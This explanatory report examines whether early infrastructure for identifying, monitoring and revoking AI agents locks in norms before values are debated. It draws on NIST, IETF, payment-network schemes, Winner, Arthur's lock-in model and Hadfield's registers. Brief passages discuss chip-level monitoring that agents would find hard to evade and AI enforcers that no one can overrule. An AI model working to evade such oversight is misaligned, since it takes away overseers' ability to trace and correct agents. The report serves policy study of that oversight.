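# Does building enforcement systems for AI agents before settling values lock in norms?

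## What is being built to identify, monitor and sanction AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as buying goods, writing to people or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which deals mainly with its user, an agent also acts on the user's behalf with third parties who may know nothing about it. A shop that receives an order from an agent has reason to ask whose agent it is, what it is allowed to do, and whom to pursue if the order is a mistake or a fraud.

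Governments, standards bodies and companies are building shared systems to identify AI agents, monitor their actions and impose consequences on them or on the people and organisations behind them. This report calls these systems enforcement infrastructure. Work has started without general agreement on what agents may do, who should answer for them, or who may shut them out. The worry is that the systems will settle these matters by default, and that later ethical or political decisions will come too late to change the result. How serious that worry is depends a good deal on what the systems consist of.

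### The parts of an enforcement system

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful overview of the field. It covers technical systems and shared protocols that sit outside an agent and shape how it interacts with the world, as distinct from work on the agent itself, such as training it to follow instructions. In the paper's traffic analogy, training the agent is like driver education, and infrastructure is like traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras.

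Chan and colleagues group the infrastructure into three functions. Attribution connects actions and facts to particular agents, users or other parties. Interaction shapes how agents deal with others. Response detects harmful actions and remedies them. The table lists the components they propose for each function. Its last column, which is not part of their scheme, matches each component to the part of enforcement it mostly serves.

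| Component | Function | What it does | Part of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Attribution | Links an agent or its actions to a person or organisation | Identity |
| Certification | Attribution | Makes, verifies and revokes claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use | Identity and sanction |
| Agent ID | Attribution | Identifies one running agent and carries facts about it, including its certificates | Identity |
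| Agent channels | Interaction | Keep agent traffic apart from a service's other traffic | Monitoring |
| Oversight layers | Interaction | Let a user or manager step in on an agent's actions | Monitoring |
| Inter-agent communication | Interaction | Helps groups of agents work together | None directly |
| Commitment devices | Interaction | Enforce commitments between agents | Sanction |
| Incident reporting | Response | Lets people or agents report problems | Monitoring |
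| Rollbacks | Response | Void or undo an agent's actions | Remedy |

An agent ID attaches to what Chan and colleagues call an instance, which is one running copy of an agent that serves a particular user and has its own memory, tools and history. Two copies of the same software can serve different people and behave differently, so one may deserve trust that the other does not.

Identity binding means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The identity does not have to be made public. A car's licence plate lets the authorities find the driver without telling passers-by the driver's name, and an agent's credential could work the same way. The credential could even reveal only that some real person is responsible.

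Little in the table looks like punishment. The main sanction is revocation, the cancelling of a credential or registration so that others refuse to deal with the holder. It works indirectly. When a certifier withdraws an agent's certificate, everyone who checks certificates stops dealing with that agent, which limits the harm it can do. Chan and colleagues compare certification to the way browsers flag websites that lack HTTPS, the encrypted form of a web connection.

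Revocation therefore works only to the extent that other parties check for it. Agent IDs, as Chan and colleagues point out, help only if others can recognise them, whereas an oversight layer or a rollback tool is useful to its first adopter. Economists say an option has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Agent IDs have this property to a high degree, and rollback tools much less so.

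### One purchase, step by step

To illustrate how the components work, suppose Dana wants a refurbished laptop for under $600 and gives the job to a shopping agent that a software company runs for her.

1. Dana delegates. She logs in, which proves who she is, and the company links the running agent to her account. That is identity binding. She then grants a limited permission: buy a laptop, pay no more than $600, finish by tomorrow. The permission takes the form of a token, a piece of data that the agent can show to others. OAuth, the usual standard for this, lets a person give software limited access without handing over a password.

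2. The agent presents its credential. At the shop's website it shows an agent ID, which names the company, points to the permission and carries any certificates, perhaps one from an auditor who has tested how the agent handles payment details. The agent also signs its request with a secret key, to show that it is the rightful holder of the token. Without that signature, a thief who copied the token could use it just as well.

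3. The shop checks. Its software verifies the signature, confirms that the shop trusts whoever issued the certificate, looks for any revocation, and compares the order with the permission. The shop may also run a separate entrance for automated customers, which is an agent channel.

4. Both sides log the action. The shop and the company each record the order, the time, the agent instance and the permission it relied on. An oversight layer might also hold the order until Dana approves it on her phone.

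5. Something goes wrong. The shop's confirmation page stalls, the agent tries again, and by morning it has placed thirty orders. Each order costs less than $600, and nobody wrote the permission so as to count them, so every check passes. The shop files an incident report with the company, and a rollback voids twenty-nine of the orders.

6. The company revokes the credential. Other shops that consult its revocation list now turn the agent away. If the token was short-lived, the company can get much the same effect by declining to issue a new one.

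Someone still has to pay for the wasted shipping. The records show that Dana gave the permission, the company ran the agent and the shop's page stalled, but not which of the three should bear the loss. Flanagan (2026) suggested in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that working out liability may be the most compelling reason to identify agents. Identification provides the evidence for deciding who is liable, but someone else has to set the rule for that decision.

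The third step also combines two checks that designers can separate. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation establishes whether the request is permitted. Flanagan noted that knowing which software is asking helps very little in deciding whether to grant the request, and a service can confirm that an agent has authority without learning who gave it. For example, the shop could sell the laptop knowing only that some verified person had approved the price.

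How much to log is a similar design decision that is easy to overlook. Two American industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, sent the US government comments on agents that buy things. According to Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, durable logs should distinguish what the human intended from what the agent did, and auditors should be able to review the terms of the delegation. In Dana's case, that would mean storing her instruction as well as the thirty orders.

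Many real deployments skip nearly all of these steps. *Back to the Future*, a 27 August 2026 post from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards and guidance, describes people sharing their own passwords with agents as a common pattern. If Dana did that, the shop would see only Dana ordering thirty laptops, the log would record the same, and the only thing to revoke would be Dana's own account. *Back to the Future* argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates them. It also warns against relying on human approval to catch mistakes, because people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading.

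### Who is building what, as of late 2026

NIST began its public work on agent identity with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which it released on 5 February 2026 and opened for comment until 2 April. The paper proposes a project on identifying agents, authorising them, delegating access to them, logging what they do, and tracking the data that flows through them. Much of the paper consists of questions, such as whether an agent's identity data should last or expire with the task, and whether an identity should belong to particular hardware, software or an organisation. Other questions cover how an operator should issue and revoke an agent's keys and how a log can resist tampering.

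Booth and colleagues intend to build on existing standards, chiefly OAuth and related standards, and to produce a practice guide with example systems made from commercial products. The guide would advise organisations but not bind them. The first phase covers only agents inside an organisation that controls both the agent and the systems it touches. It excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, which is how the shop would see Dana's agent. Later phases could cover public-facing agents.

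The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme note for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk scheduled for 10 November on what NIST would do next. The August post drew on the comments and promised a follow-up on the principles that a durable design needs. The follow-up, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), came out on 27 October. Booth wrote it with three NIST colleagues as the second post in a blog series, so its tenets are published advice from NIST staff and fall well short of a standard.

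NIST has finished one relevant document, the final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which it announced on 15 September (NIST, 2026). They cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.) The guidelines apply to tokens in general, not specifically to those held by AI agents. NIST plans to use them in the agent project, so the most settled part of its programme is also the least specific to agents.

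PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, wanted digital IDs for agents and said that government agencies still lacked a unified system for establishing the identity of their own agents.

Standards for the wider internet come largely from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body whose participants write the protocols computers use to communicate. Flanagan, who follows digital identity standards and took part in the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, described identifying agents as a recurring theme there. The OAuth working group and WIMSE, a group on identity for software workloads, held a joint session that dealt partly with an old ambiguity in OAuth client identifiers. An identifier may refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it, and people have often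 been careless about which they mean. The ambiguity is harder to ignore when agents create subagents, since a shop may need to know whether it is dealing with Dana's agent or with a helper it started a minute ago.

A separate session in San Francisco, Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), covered how to trace a delegation through a chain of agents. It was a "Birds of a Feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to explore whether a topic deserves a working group. Work at that stage may never become a standard, and if it does, it will be years before it is hard to change.

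Individual companies also submit proposals, which are easy to mistake for standards. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft dated 26 August, sets out one firm's scheme for agent trust and identity. An Internet-Draft is a working document that lapses after six months unless it is renewed or replaced, and this one expires on 27 February 2027. It shows that a company wants a standard but gives little indication of whether the IETF will adopt one.

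Signed web requests have got further. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, a bot's operator publishes a public key at a known web address and signs each of the bot's requests with the matching private key. A website can then check which operator sent the request. Bots have traditionally just stated a name in the request, which anyone can copy. The scheme uses HTTP Message Signatures, a standard published in 2024 by the IETF, which set up a working group for the bot-specific part in 2025. A valid signature alone doesn't establish who the user is or whether the user approved a purchase.

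Payment networks have begun to cover consumer uses of agents, which NIST set aside. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025, and Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol that October. Both schemes aim to let a shop recognise an approved agent and tie the agent's order to a cardholder who has agreed to pay. Mastercard extended its practice of replacing card numbers with tokens, while Visa built on signed web requests. Both networks already connect shops and banks around the world, so they can offer an agent credential to businesses that are used to following their rules.

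Other consumer efforts are younger. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is looking at authenticators for agents that bind to a user's identity. In August, NIST described this work as still in its early phases. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) reported in September that FIDO, GLEIF (a foundation that oversees identifiers for companies) and iProov (a face-verification firm) were all working on ways to verify agents or obtain human approval for their actions.

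Companies can already choose among products and published designs for controlling AI agents internally. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published version 1.0 of its design guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), on 20 March. In September, the chipmaker Nvidia released its Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines software controls on a running agent with optional hardware monitoring, according to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026). Chip-level monitoring would be hard for an agent to evade, and it would give the hardware maker a role in enforcement that shops and payment networks do not have.

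Practitioners warn against reading too much into announcements. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, told NIST in March that people expect detailed results from identity systems that are still maturing, and that there is a gap between those expectations and what organisations have put in place. The projects listed here are also separate. They share no registry of agents or revocation list, and one scheme may not recognise another's credentials.

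### Three claims inside one question

Whether building these systems locks in norms depends on what "norms" and "lock in" mean. A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect each other to follow and may punish each other for breaking. Software that rejects unsigned requests becomes part of a norm only when shops expect other shops to reject unsigned agents too, and think badly of those that don't or refuse to do business with them.

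A value choice is a design decision that favours one group's interests or one moral aim over another, whether or not the designer intended it. Path dependence is the way earlier choices affect how difficult or likely later ones are. Lock-in is the strongest form of path dependence, in which changing course takes so much money or effort, or is so hard to coordinate, that it does not happen even when most people would prefer it.

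The question can be divided into three claims, each stronger than the last. Suppose shops decide to accept only agents bound to a government-issued identity document.

- The system contains a value choice. The rule puts traceability ahead of anonymity, and it shuts out people who have no such document. Anyone can establish this by reading the specification, even before the first shop adopts it.
- Changing that choice is costly. Once ten thousand shops have written checkout software, fraud rules and insurance contracts around the identity document, dropping the requirement means altering all of them. Settling this takes evidence about what comparable changes have cost, and who paid.
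- Changing it becomes impossible. Most shops might come to prefer a looser rule, and yet none will move first, because an early mover would attract the fraudsters whom everyone else turns away. "Impossible" here is a practical matter, since no law of nature prevents the change. The evidence to look for is a case in which most of the people affected wanted a change, had time to make it, and still failed.

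An enforcement system can involve many contestable value choices and still be easy to change, while a harmless convention can be nearly impossible to change. People easily confuse whether a system involves value choices with whether it will last. A critic may show that a credential scheme excludes somebody and wrongly conclude that the exclusion will last forever, while a defender may wrongly conclude that the scheme involved no value choices because engineers can update the software.

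Positions in the debate differ on which of the three claims are true. The strongest warning against building early depends on all three. Someone who favours building enforcement systems first may doubt that an identifier or a log involves much of a value choice, because the same log can be used to enforce many different rules. Sceptics about lock-in can accept that the systems contain value choices and are hard to change, and deny only that those choices are permanent. Those who would build now and plan for revision think designers can make the systems easier or harder to change, so whether the third claim is true depends on decisions the builders have not yet made.

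## The case that enforcement systems fix values before they are debated

The fear of early lock-in doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. Engineers have to settle certain matters before a system can run at all, whether or not anyone has debated them, and each new user makes the settlement harder to reopen. In its strongest form the argument has five steps:

1. Every enforcement system contains value choices. Somebody decides who can obtain an agent ID, what it reveals and which conduct leads to revocation, and each decision favours some people over others.
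2. Adoption brings increasing returns. Every shop that accepts a credential gives the next shop more reason to accept the same one, so an early lead grows.
3. Those who gain from the system defend it. They have money, expertise and seats on the committees that could change it.
4. People come to see what is enforced as what is right. Once shops have turned away anonymous agents for ten years, sending one looks like a sign of guilt.
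5. Ethical debate therefore arrives too late. By the time the public decides what agents should be allowed to do, changing the system costs too much, and few people still see a reason to change it.

Different writers supply these steps, mostly from work on older technologies, and some steps have much better support than others.

### How a design can favour some people

The first step owes most to the political theorist Langdon Winner, whose *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) argued that the design of a device can settle a question of power before anyone uses it. His best-known example is about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks, had them made too low for twelve-foot buses. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that this kept poor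 and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from the park at Jones Beach. *Path Dependence* (Ein Habar, 2023) quotes Moses's former chief engineer, Sidney Shapiro, on the advantage over legislation, which a later government can amend: "You can't change a bridge after it's up".

The story may be wrong. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, pointed out that park authorities across the United States kept buses and trucks off parkways anyway. Ordinary roads and a railway also served Long Island, and Caro's evidence for the motive consisted of two interviews. But the planning historian Thomas Campanella doubted the story only until he measured the bridges. According to History News Network's *Fact Check*, he compared the original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found Moses's substantially lower. This makes Shapiro's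 account of the motive more believable, but it does not show that the bridges kept anyone off the beach, since the ban on buses would have stopped the same people.

If Joerges is right about the ban on buses, the bridges would have mattered only after its repeal, when buses would have been legal but still too tall to pass under them. Software that enforces an existing law on agents could work the same way. Nobody would notice that the rule was also in the code until a legislature repealed the law and shops kept rejecting the same agents.

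Joerges also objected more generally that the power of a built thing lies in who has the authority to decide its use, and hardly ever in its form. In *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), a reply to two critics, he made clear that he did not regard his version of the bridge story as definitive, and that he doubted Winner's claim for any technical object. His objection is useful for thinking about agent IDs, because a certificate excludes nobody until shops decide whose certificates to trust. Much of the value choice therefore lies in the list of trusted issuers, which a shop can edit, and much less of it in the cryptography. But the format still matters, because if its designers left out any way to prove that a real person stands behind an agent without naming that person, a shop that would accept such a proof cannot ask for it.

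Winner's argument doesn't depend on the bridges, or on anyone intending harm. His other examples include the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who had alleged a plot. A certificate that requires an expensive security audit could similarly affect the companies that make agents. A large company could easily pay the fee, but a two-person firm might give up, even if the auditors cared only about safety.

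He also considered a stronger possibility, that some technologies require a particular kind of authority. An atom bomb needs a strict chain of command whoever governs the country. Revocation requires authority to a lesser degree, because someone must have the power to cancel a credential and others must respect the cancellation. But it doesn't technically require a single central registry, since ten competing certifiers could each keep their own list. A central registry might be convenient, and it would suit an authoritarian government well.

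The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig applied similar thinking to software. Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, called code the regulator of life online because it determines how easy it is to protect privacy or to censor speech. He warned that people who think of liberty only as freedom from government fail to notice this regulation. Lessig (2000), in a draft of *Cyberspace's Constitution*, wrote that the architecture of the internet "embeds values and practices". He did not conclude that regulation by code was illegitimate. Lessig (1999), in *The Code Is the Law*, judged it by whether it happens in the open and advances fundamental values, and thought that identification systems built into open code at least let readers of the code see what they do. A published agent ID specification would pass the test of openness, while a secret fraud score that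 decides which IDs a shop accepts would fail it.

Laura DeNardis, who studies internet governance, made this case about technical standards in *Protocol Politics* (2009), her history of the addressing system IPv6. One early way of forming an IPv6 address included a fixed number taken from the device's hardware, which would have let websites recognise the same laptop wherever it connected. This engineering convenience was also a decision about privacy. After objections, the IETF published a method for using temporary addresses in 2001, while IPv6 still had few users. DeNardis also observed that anyone may join the IETF's work, but that taking part demands technical knowledge, time and money. This suggests it is fairer to complain about who can join the debate than to say there was none. NIST's draft paper drew many responses, so some debate is under way, but few of the people whom agents will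 write to, buy from or compete with are likely to join it.

So the first step is sound but modest. It shows that designers are choosing for other people, but not that the choices are bad or that anyone will be stuck with them. Bridges last because concrete is durable, but software is more fragile. *Regulation by Software*, a law review note that criticises Lessig's comparison of code with physical architecture, points out that a hacker can make a program destroy itself but can't do the same to a highway. If an agent ID scheme becomes hard to change, it will have to be because people depend on it.

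### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how this can happen in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the working paper behind a famous 1989 article. In his model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Each person picks whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. A technology's worth to a person is how much they like it for its own sake plus a gain from each person who has already chosen it.

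Let a and b be the adopter's own values for A and B, let r be the gain from each extra user, and let nA and nB be the numbers of users so far. A is then worth a + r × nA, and B is worth b + r × nB. Someone who prefers A will still choose B when

b + r × nB > a + r × nA, or equivalently nB − nA > (a − b)/r.

The right-hand side is the lead that B needs in order to win over a person who would rather have A.

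Suppose shops must choose between two agent ID schemes. Scheme A proves only that some verified person stands behind an agent, while scheme B reveals the person's name. Half of the shops care most about customers' privacy and value A at 10 and B at 8. The other half care most about chasing debts and value A at 8 and B at 10. Each extra user adds 0.1 to a scheme's value, because agent companies put more effort into supporting a popular scheme. The threshold is (10 − 8)/0.1 = 20, so a shop that prefers A will choose B once B leads by more than 20 users.

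The shops arrive in random order, so at first the lead is equally likely to move up or down by one. Each shop follows its own preference as long as neither scheme is more than 20 ahead (assuming it also does so when there is a tie). Once either scheme is 21 ahead, every later shop chooses the leader regardless of its own preference, and the lead only grows. Arthur showed that one technology is certain to take the whole market eventually, but that knowing everyone's preferences is not enough to predict which one, because the outcome depends on the order of arrival.

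If the two schemes start level, each has an even chance of winning, and the contest takes 441 shops on average. If A starts with a lead of 10, perhaps because ten shops joined a pilot programme, its chance rises to 31 in 42, or about 74 per cent, even though the merits of the two schemes haven't changed.

Now suppose B wins. At that moment, a payment worth slightly more than 0.1 would persuade a privacy-minded shop to choose A. After 1,000 more shops have joined, B leads by 1,021, and the payment would have to exceed 100, which is ten times what the shop thinks A is worth for its own sake. Arthur concluded that small subsidies have no effect after lock-in, and that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the process toward it at the start.

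The same arithmetic shows when an ethical debate ends too late to change what shops choose. Suppose a public debate about privacy convinces every shop, including those that used to prefer B, to value A at 20 and B at 8. The threshold is now 120. If the debate ends before about a hundred more shops have joined after B's victory, every new shop chooses A and B's lead begins to shrink. If it ends later, every new shop still chooses B, even though all shops now prefer A and each would be better off if everyone used A.

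The threshold and the wait for lock-in depend heavily on r. If each extra user adds only 0.01, the threshold rises from 20 to 200 and the average wait grows from 441 shops to more than 40,000, because the wait increases roughly with the square of the threshold. Agent IDs have a high r, as do railway gauges. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. Rollback tools have a low r, so people who warn about lock-in across all enforcement infrastructure overlook large differences in r between its parts.

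Arthur acknowledged that in his model nobody can wait and see, act on a guess about what others will choose, or own and promote a technology. Agent credentials break all three assumptions, most obviously the last, because Visa and Mastercard can pay or pressure shops to adopt their schemes. Dropping these assumptions doesn't always weaken the lock-in result. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that rational expectations about later choices can make lock-in worse, since people join the scheme they expect to win. But if the gains from extra users eventually level off, two technologies may share the market.

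Converters are a more damaging omission. Suppose a service translates between the two ID schemes, so that a shop on A gets 90 per cent of the benefit of each user on B, and vice versa. Only the remaining 10 per cent depends on which scheme is ahead, so the threshold rises from 20 to 200. A perfect converter removes the threshold altogether. Companies could build converters between today's separate schemes if enough customers wanted them. However, a converter cannot supply a name that the other scheme never collected, though it can remove one from a credential for a shop that doesn't want it.

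People can also agree to change together, or a government can make them. Arthur's opening example was the side of the road people drive on, where no driver gains by changing alone. Sweden changed sides on a single day in 1967, even though voters had rejected the idea in a referendum twelve years earlier. The change required a government with authority over every road in the country, and no one has comparable authority over agent credentials that cross borders. A payment network comes closest, because it can set a date by which all its shops must comply.

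The second step therefore follows if people gain a lot when others adopt the same scheme, converting between schemes works poorly, and nobody can move everyone at once. Whether these assumptions hold depends on the facts of each scheme. Arthur wrote that it remained to be shown whether his results applied to any part of the real economy, and economists still dispute his best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard.

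### Who defends the system

Arthur's account leaves out political power, since its adopters do not lobby. The political scientist Paul Pierson added it in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), where he argued that politics is even more prone to self-reinforcement than markets are. Dissatisfied citizens usually have to persuade many others to act and must obey the existing rules in the meantime, whereas dissatisfied customers can try a rival product. Those who hold authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour, which weakens their opponents in the next contest. Political results are also hard to trace to their causes, so people learn slowly from mistakes. And people who write a law or constitution often make it difficult to amend in order to bind their successors.

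Several groups would probably play these parts in a system for identifying agents. Auditors would earn fees from certification. Fraud departments would build their methods around the data in an ID, and police would come to rely on the logs. Large agent companies might complain about the cost of compliance but benefit because smaller rivals could not afford it. Each group would have staff who understand the specification and a reason to attend the meetings about it. The people harmed by the system would be scattered, and some would not know that they had lost anything, such as a person who sees only a failed purchase when their agent lacks a credential.

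This is plausible, but Pierson described a tendency, and the people who benefit from a system do not always defend it. In Winner's account, the McCormick reaper factory in Chicago spent an estimated $500,000 in the mid-1880s on pneumatic moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost. The owner wanted them because unskilled men could run them, so he could get rid of the skilled men who had organised a union. The company abandoned the machines after three years, even though it had gained from them.

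By then, though, the union was gone, and that was harder to reverse than the machines were. People overlook this possibility when they ask only whether a system can be changed. If an expensive certificate drove small agent companies out of business, scrapping it three years later would not bring them back.

### From enforced to approved

The fourth step is the weakest as it stands, but the argument needs it to reach a conclusion about norms as well as costs. Winner comes closest to supporting it. He observed that in societies built on large technical systems, people increasingly treat moral reasons as irrelevant beside the practical need to keep the systems running. Someone who appeals to liberty or equality is told that this is no way to run a railroad. The need to prevent fraud by agents could easily be used to dismiss such appeals in the same way.

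But Winner described people who set moral reasons aside, which is different from coming to believe the system is morally right. A shop owner may reject anonymous agents because her insurer requires it, even though she thinks the rule is stupid. If her competitors feel the same, the rule is widely enforced but no norm supports it. Enforcement can continue for years despite widespread disapproval. The United States enforced Prohibition, with mixed success, for almost fourteen years before repealing it.

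Enforcing a rule might plausibly lead people to approve of it. Younger people may never see the alternative, and others may assume that a rule with penalties must have had a good reason. Less obviously, enforcement can change the evidence. Suppose that 1,000 anonymous agents visit a shop and 50 of them are fraudulent, a rate of 5 per cent. The shop starts to favour agents with IDs, and 900 of the honest agents obtain one. Of the 100 agents that remain anonymous, 50 are fraudulent, so the rate has risen to 50 per cent without anyone behaving worse. If the owner now concludes that anonymity is a sign of fraud, she is right about the agents she now sees, and her conclusion seems to justify the rule, even though the rule produced most of the pattern.

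None of this shows how often people come to approve of a rule because it is enforced, or how strong the effect is. A before-and-after survey could not isolate that effect, because people might also come to approve of a rule after learning that it works, which would be harmless. A better study would compare similar groups that were assigned different rules more or less by accident, including some rules that do no good. Experiments on punishment come closer to this than anything in Winner or Lessig.

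This step is also in tension with the ones before it. If people have come to approve of the system, the frustrated majority that lock-in implies does not exist, and opponents have to show that the approval is itself a product of the system and would not survive reflection. That is much harder to establish than the cost of rewriting checkout software. Those who make the argument can avoid the difficulty by dropping the fourth step, because high costs and determined defenders are enough to make an ethical debate ineffective. But they would then have to give up the claim that the system changes people's values as well as their options.

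### How late is too late

Winner thought that choice is widest when people first introduce a technology and that "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes" after the first commitments. One of his own examples suggests that this is too strong. For generations, builders and manufacturers produced buses, buildings and pavements that many disabled people could not use, more from neglect than from intent. In the 1970s disabled Americans organised and publicised the injustice, and Winner reported that a whole range of these things was being redesigned and rebuilt. Disabled people bore much of the burden of the delay, in the years when they could not get about. The example suggests that late changes are expensive but possible.

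In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill makes the most ambitious case that present actions can have permanent effects, answering the objection that those effects will eventually fade. His summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, lists several developments that he thinks could make effects last extremely long. They include a global concentration of power and also institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Human officials retire and their successors reinterpret old rules, but an AI enforcer could keep applying the same interpretation for as long as somebody, or another AI system, kept it running.

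MacAskill says he isn't very confident that such events will occur, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth trying to steer. His argument also concerns something far more extreme than today's revocation lists, which the people who run them can edit and courts can order them to change. His argument gives little reason to expect that a credential format from 2026 will outlast the companies that use it. The concern becomes more serious if AI agents take over enforcement and nobody keeps the power to overrule them.

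Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, cites Pierson in arguing that governance can respond too slowly to shape AI before its course is locked in. He concludes that governments should anticipate problems instead of regulating after deployment. He describes his propositions as conceptual and not yet tested, so they restate the fifth step more than they confirm it.

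Acting early is cheaper in Arthur's model, where an early payment of a little over 0.1 has the same effect as a later one of more than 100. But Arthur recommended that governments act early when they already have a clear favourite. With AI agents, the original problem is that people don't agree on which outcome to favour. This is an instance of the problem the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980, that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects.

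## The case for building the machinery first

If people know too little to choose good rules for AI agents, they could first build the institutions that would help them choose. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield makes the fullest case for this order in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). She thinks the debate about AI governance has focused on which rules to adopt and has taken for granted the registers, courts and regulators that make rules work.

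### Process before substance

Hadfield separates substantive law, which covers what people may do and what they owe each other, from process-based law, which sets up the records, bodies and procedures for making and applying those rules. A ban on agents buying prescription drugs would be substantive, and so would a rule that Dana's software company must pay for shipping the unwanted laptops. A law requiring every agent to appear on a public register, with an address for court papers, would be process-based and would leave the questions about drugs and shipping open.

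Hadfield uses "registration" to mean a formal requirement that a government agency know about a person, company, piece of property or product before it can legally take part in a jurisdiction. She calls the result "legibility", a term from the political scientist James Scott. Rulers who wanted to tax land needed maps showing who held each plot, and then they needed people to keep fixed surnames. American authorities now register cars, pesticides and medical devices, but the United States has no register specifically for AI, while China has registers for algorithms and chatbots. Hadfield doesn't dwell on Scott's warning about legibility. His book is about state schemes that failed, and it treats legibility as one of the conditions that let officials do so much damage.

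Hadfield proposes two registers for AI. One would cover frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. In 2023 she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly suggested that developers tell the government, in confidence, how large such a model is, what data went into it, how they tested it and what risks they know of. The model would not have to pass any test. Hadfield claims that governments need not settle disputes about AI's risks before setting up this register. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, are sure that it could destroy humanity, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with them, is sure that such fears are ridiculous. Governments can't tell who is right, and she argues that a register would give them evidence to help find out.

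The other register would cover agents, and courts would be its main users. Suppose someone tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, a test that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed in 2023. The agent would have to order goods, sign contracts and perhaps hire people. If it failed to pay a supplier, the supplier would need to know whom to sue and where to send the claim. Making the user responsible doesn't help a supplier who has no way to find the user.

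Company registration solves the same problem for another kind of artificial actor. An American state requires a company doing business there to record a legal address and to name someone who will accept court papers on its behalf. The unpaid supplier can then sue the company without tracking down its shareholders. Hadfield wants something similar for AI agents, and argues that it would be useful whichever liability rule a legislature later picks:

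- If the law makes users or developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, the register has to connect each agent to one of them.
- If the law makes agents legal persons, able to own property and be sued in their own names, the register has to record which assets and obligations belong to which agent.

A legislature could therefore start building the register now and choose between these rules later. But the two rules would require quite different records, so a register designed for the first would need extensive rebuilding to serve the second.

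Other legal scholars have worked out variants. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Kevin Werbach proposes tiered registration modelled on corporate law, with a basic tier that gives an agent a unique identifier and makes it visible to the legal system. Chan and colleagues support the same division of labour. Their paper describes agent infrastructure as "a platform for policies and norms" and leaves liability to be settled elsewhere. This agreement is not fully independent, since Hadfield is one of the paper's senior authors.

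The claim about disputed risks is also stronger for models than for agents. Confidential disclosure about a model to a government office changes little for anyone else, but an agent register would be public, and shops, banks and suppliers would act on its contents.

### Rules need information

Noam Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, reaches a similar position from agency law, the body of law about people who act on behalf of others. He leaves open the largest value question, which is whether an agent should serve its user, the company that built it, some wider public, or a mixture of these. But he says that dealing with conflicts among those interests depends on being able to see what agents are doing. Seeing this lets people spot problems, prevent or limit them, and check whether a rule is working.

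Runaway orders show why a shared record might matter. Suppose a thousand shops each see one or two cases like Dana's. No single shop can tell whether the cause is bad confirmation pages, one badly made agent, or users who write careless instructions, and each explanation suggests a different law. If the shops recorded agent IDs in the same format, somebody could compare the cases. This is easier with agents than with human employees, because developers can design agents to log their actions automatically.

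Some sensible-looking rules could also backfire in ways that are hard to predict. Kolt considers the rule that an agent with special skills should meet a higher standard of care than a general-purpose one. This might lead rich companies such as OpenAI and Google to avoid building specialised agents, leaving that work to smaller firms that produce less safe ones. Whether this would happen is an empirical question.

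Voluntary disclosure has not filled the gap, and existing legal duties have only partly filled it. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

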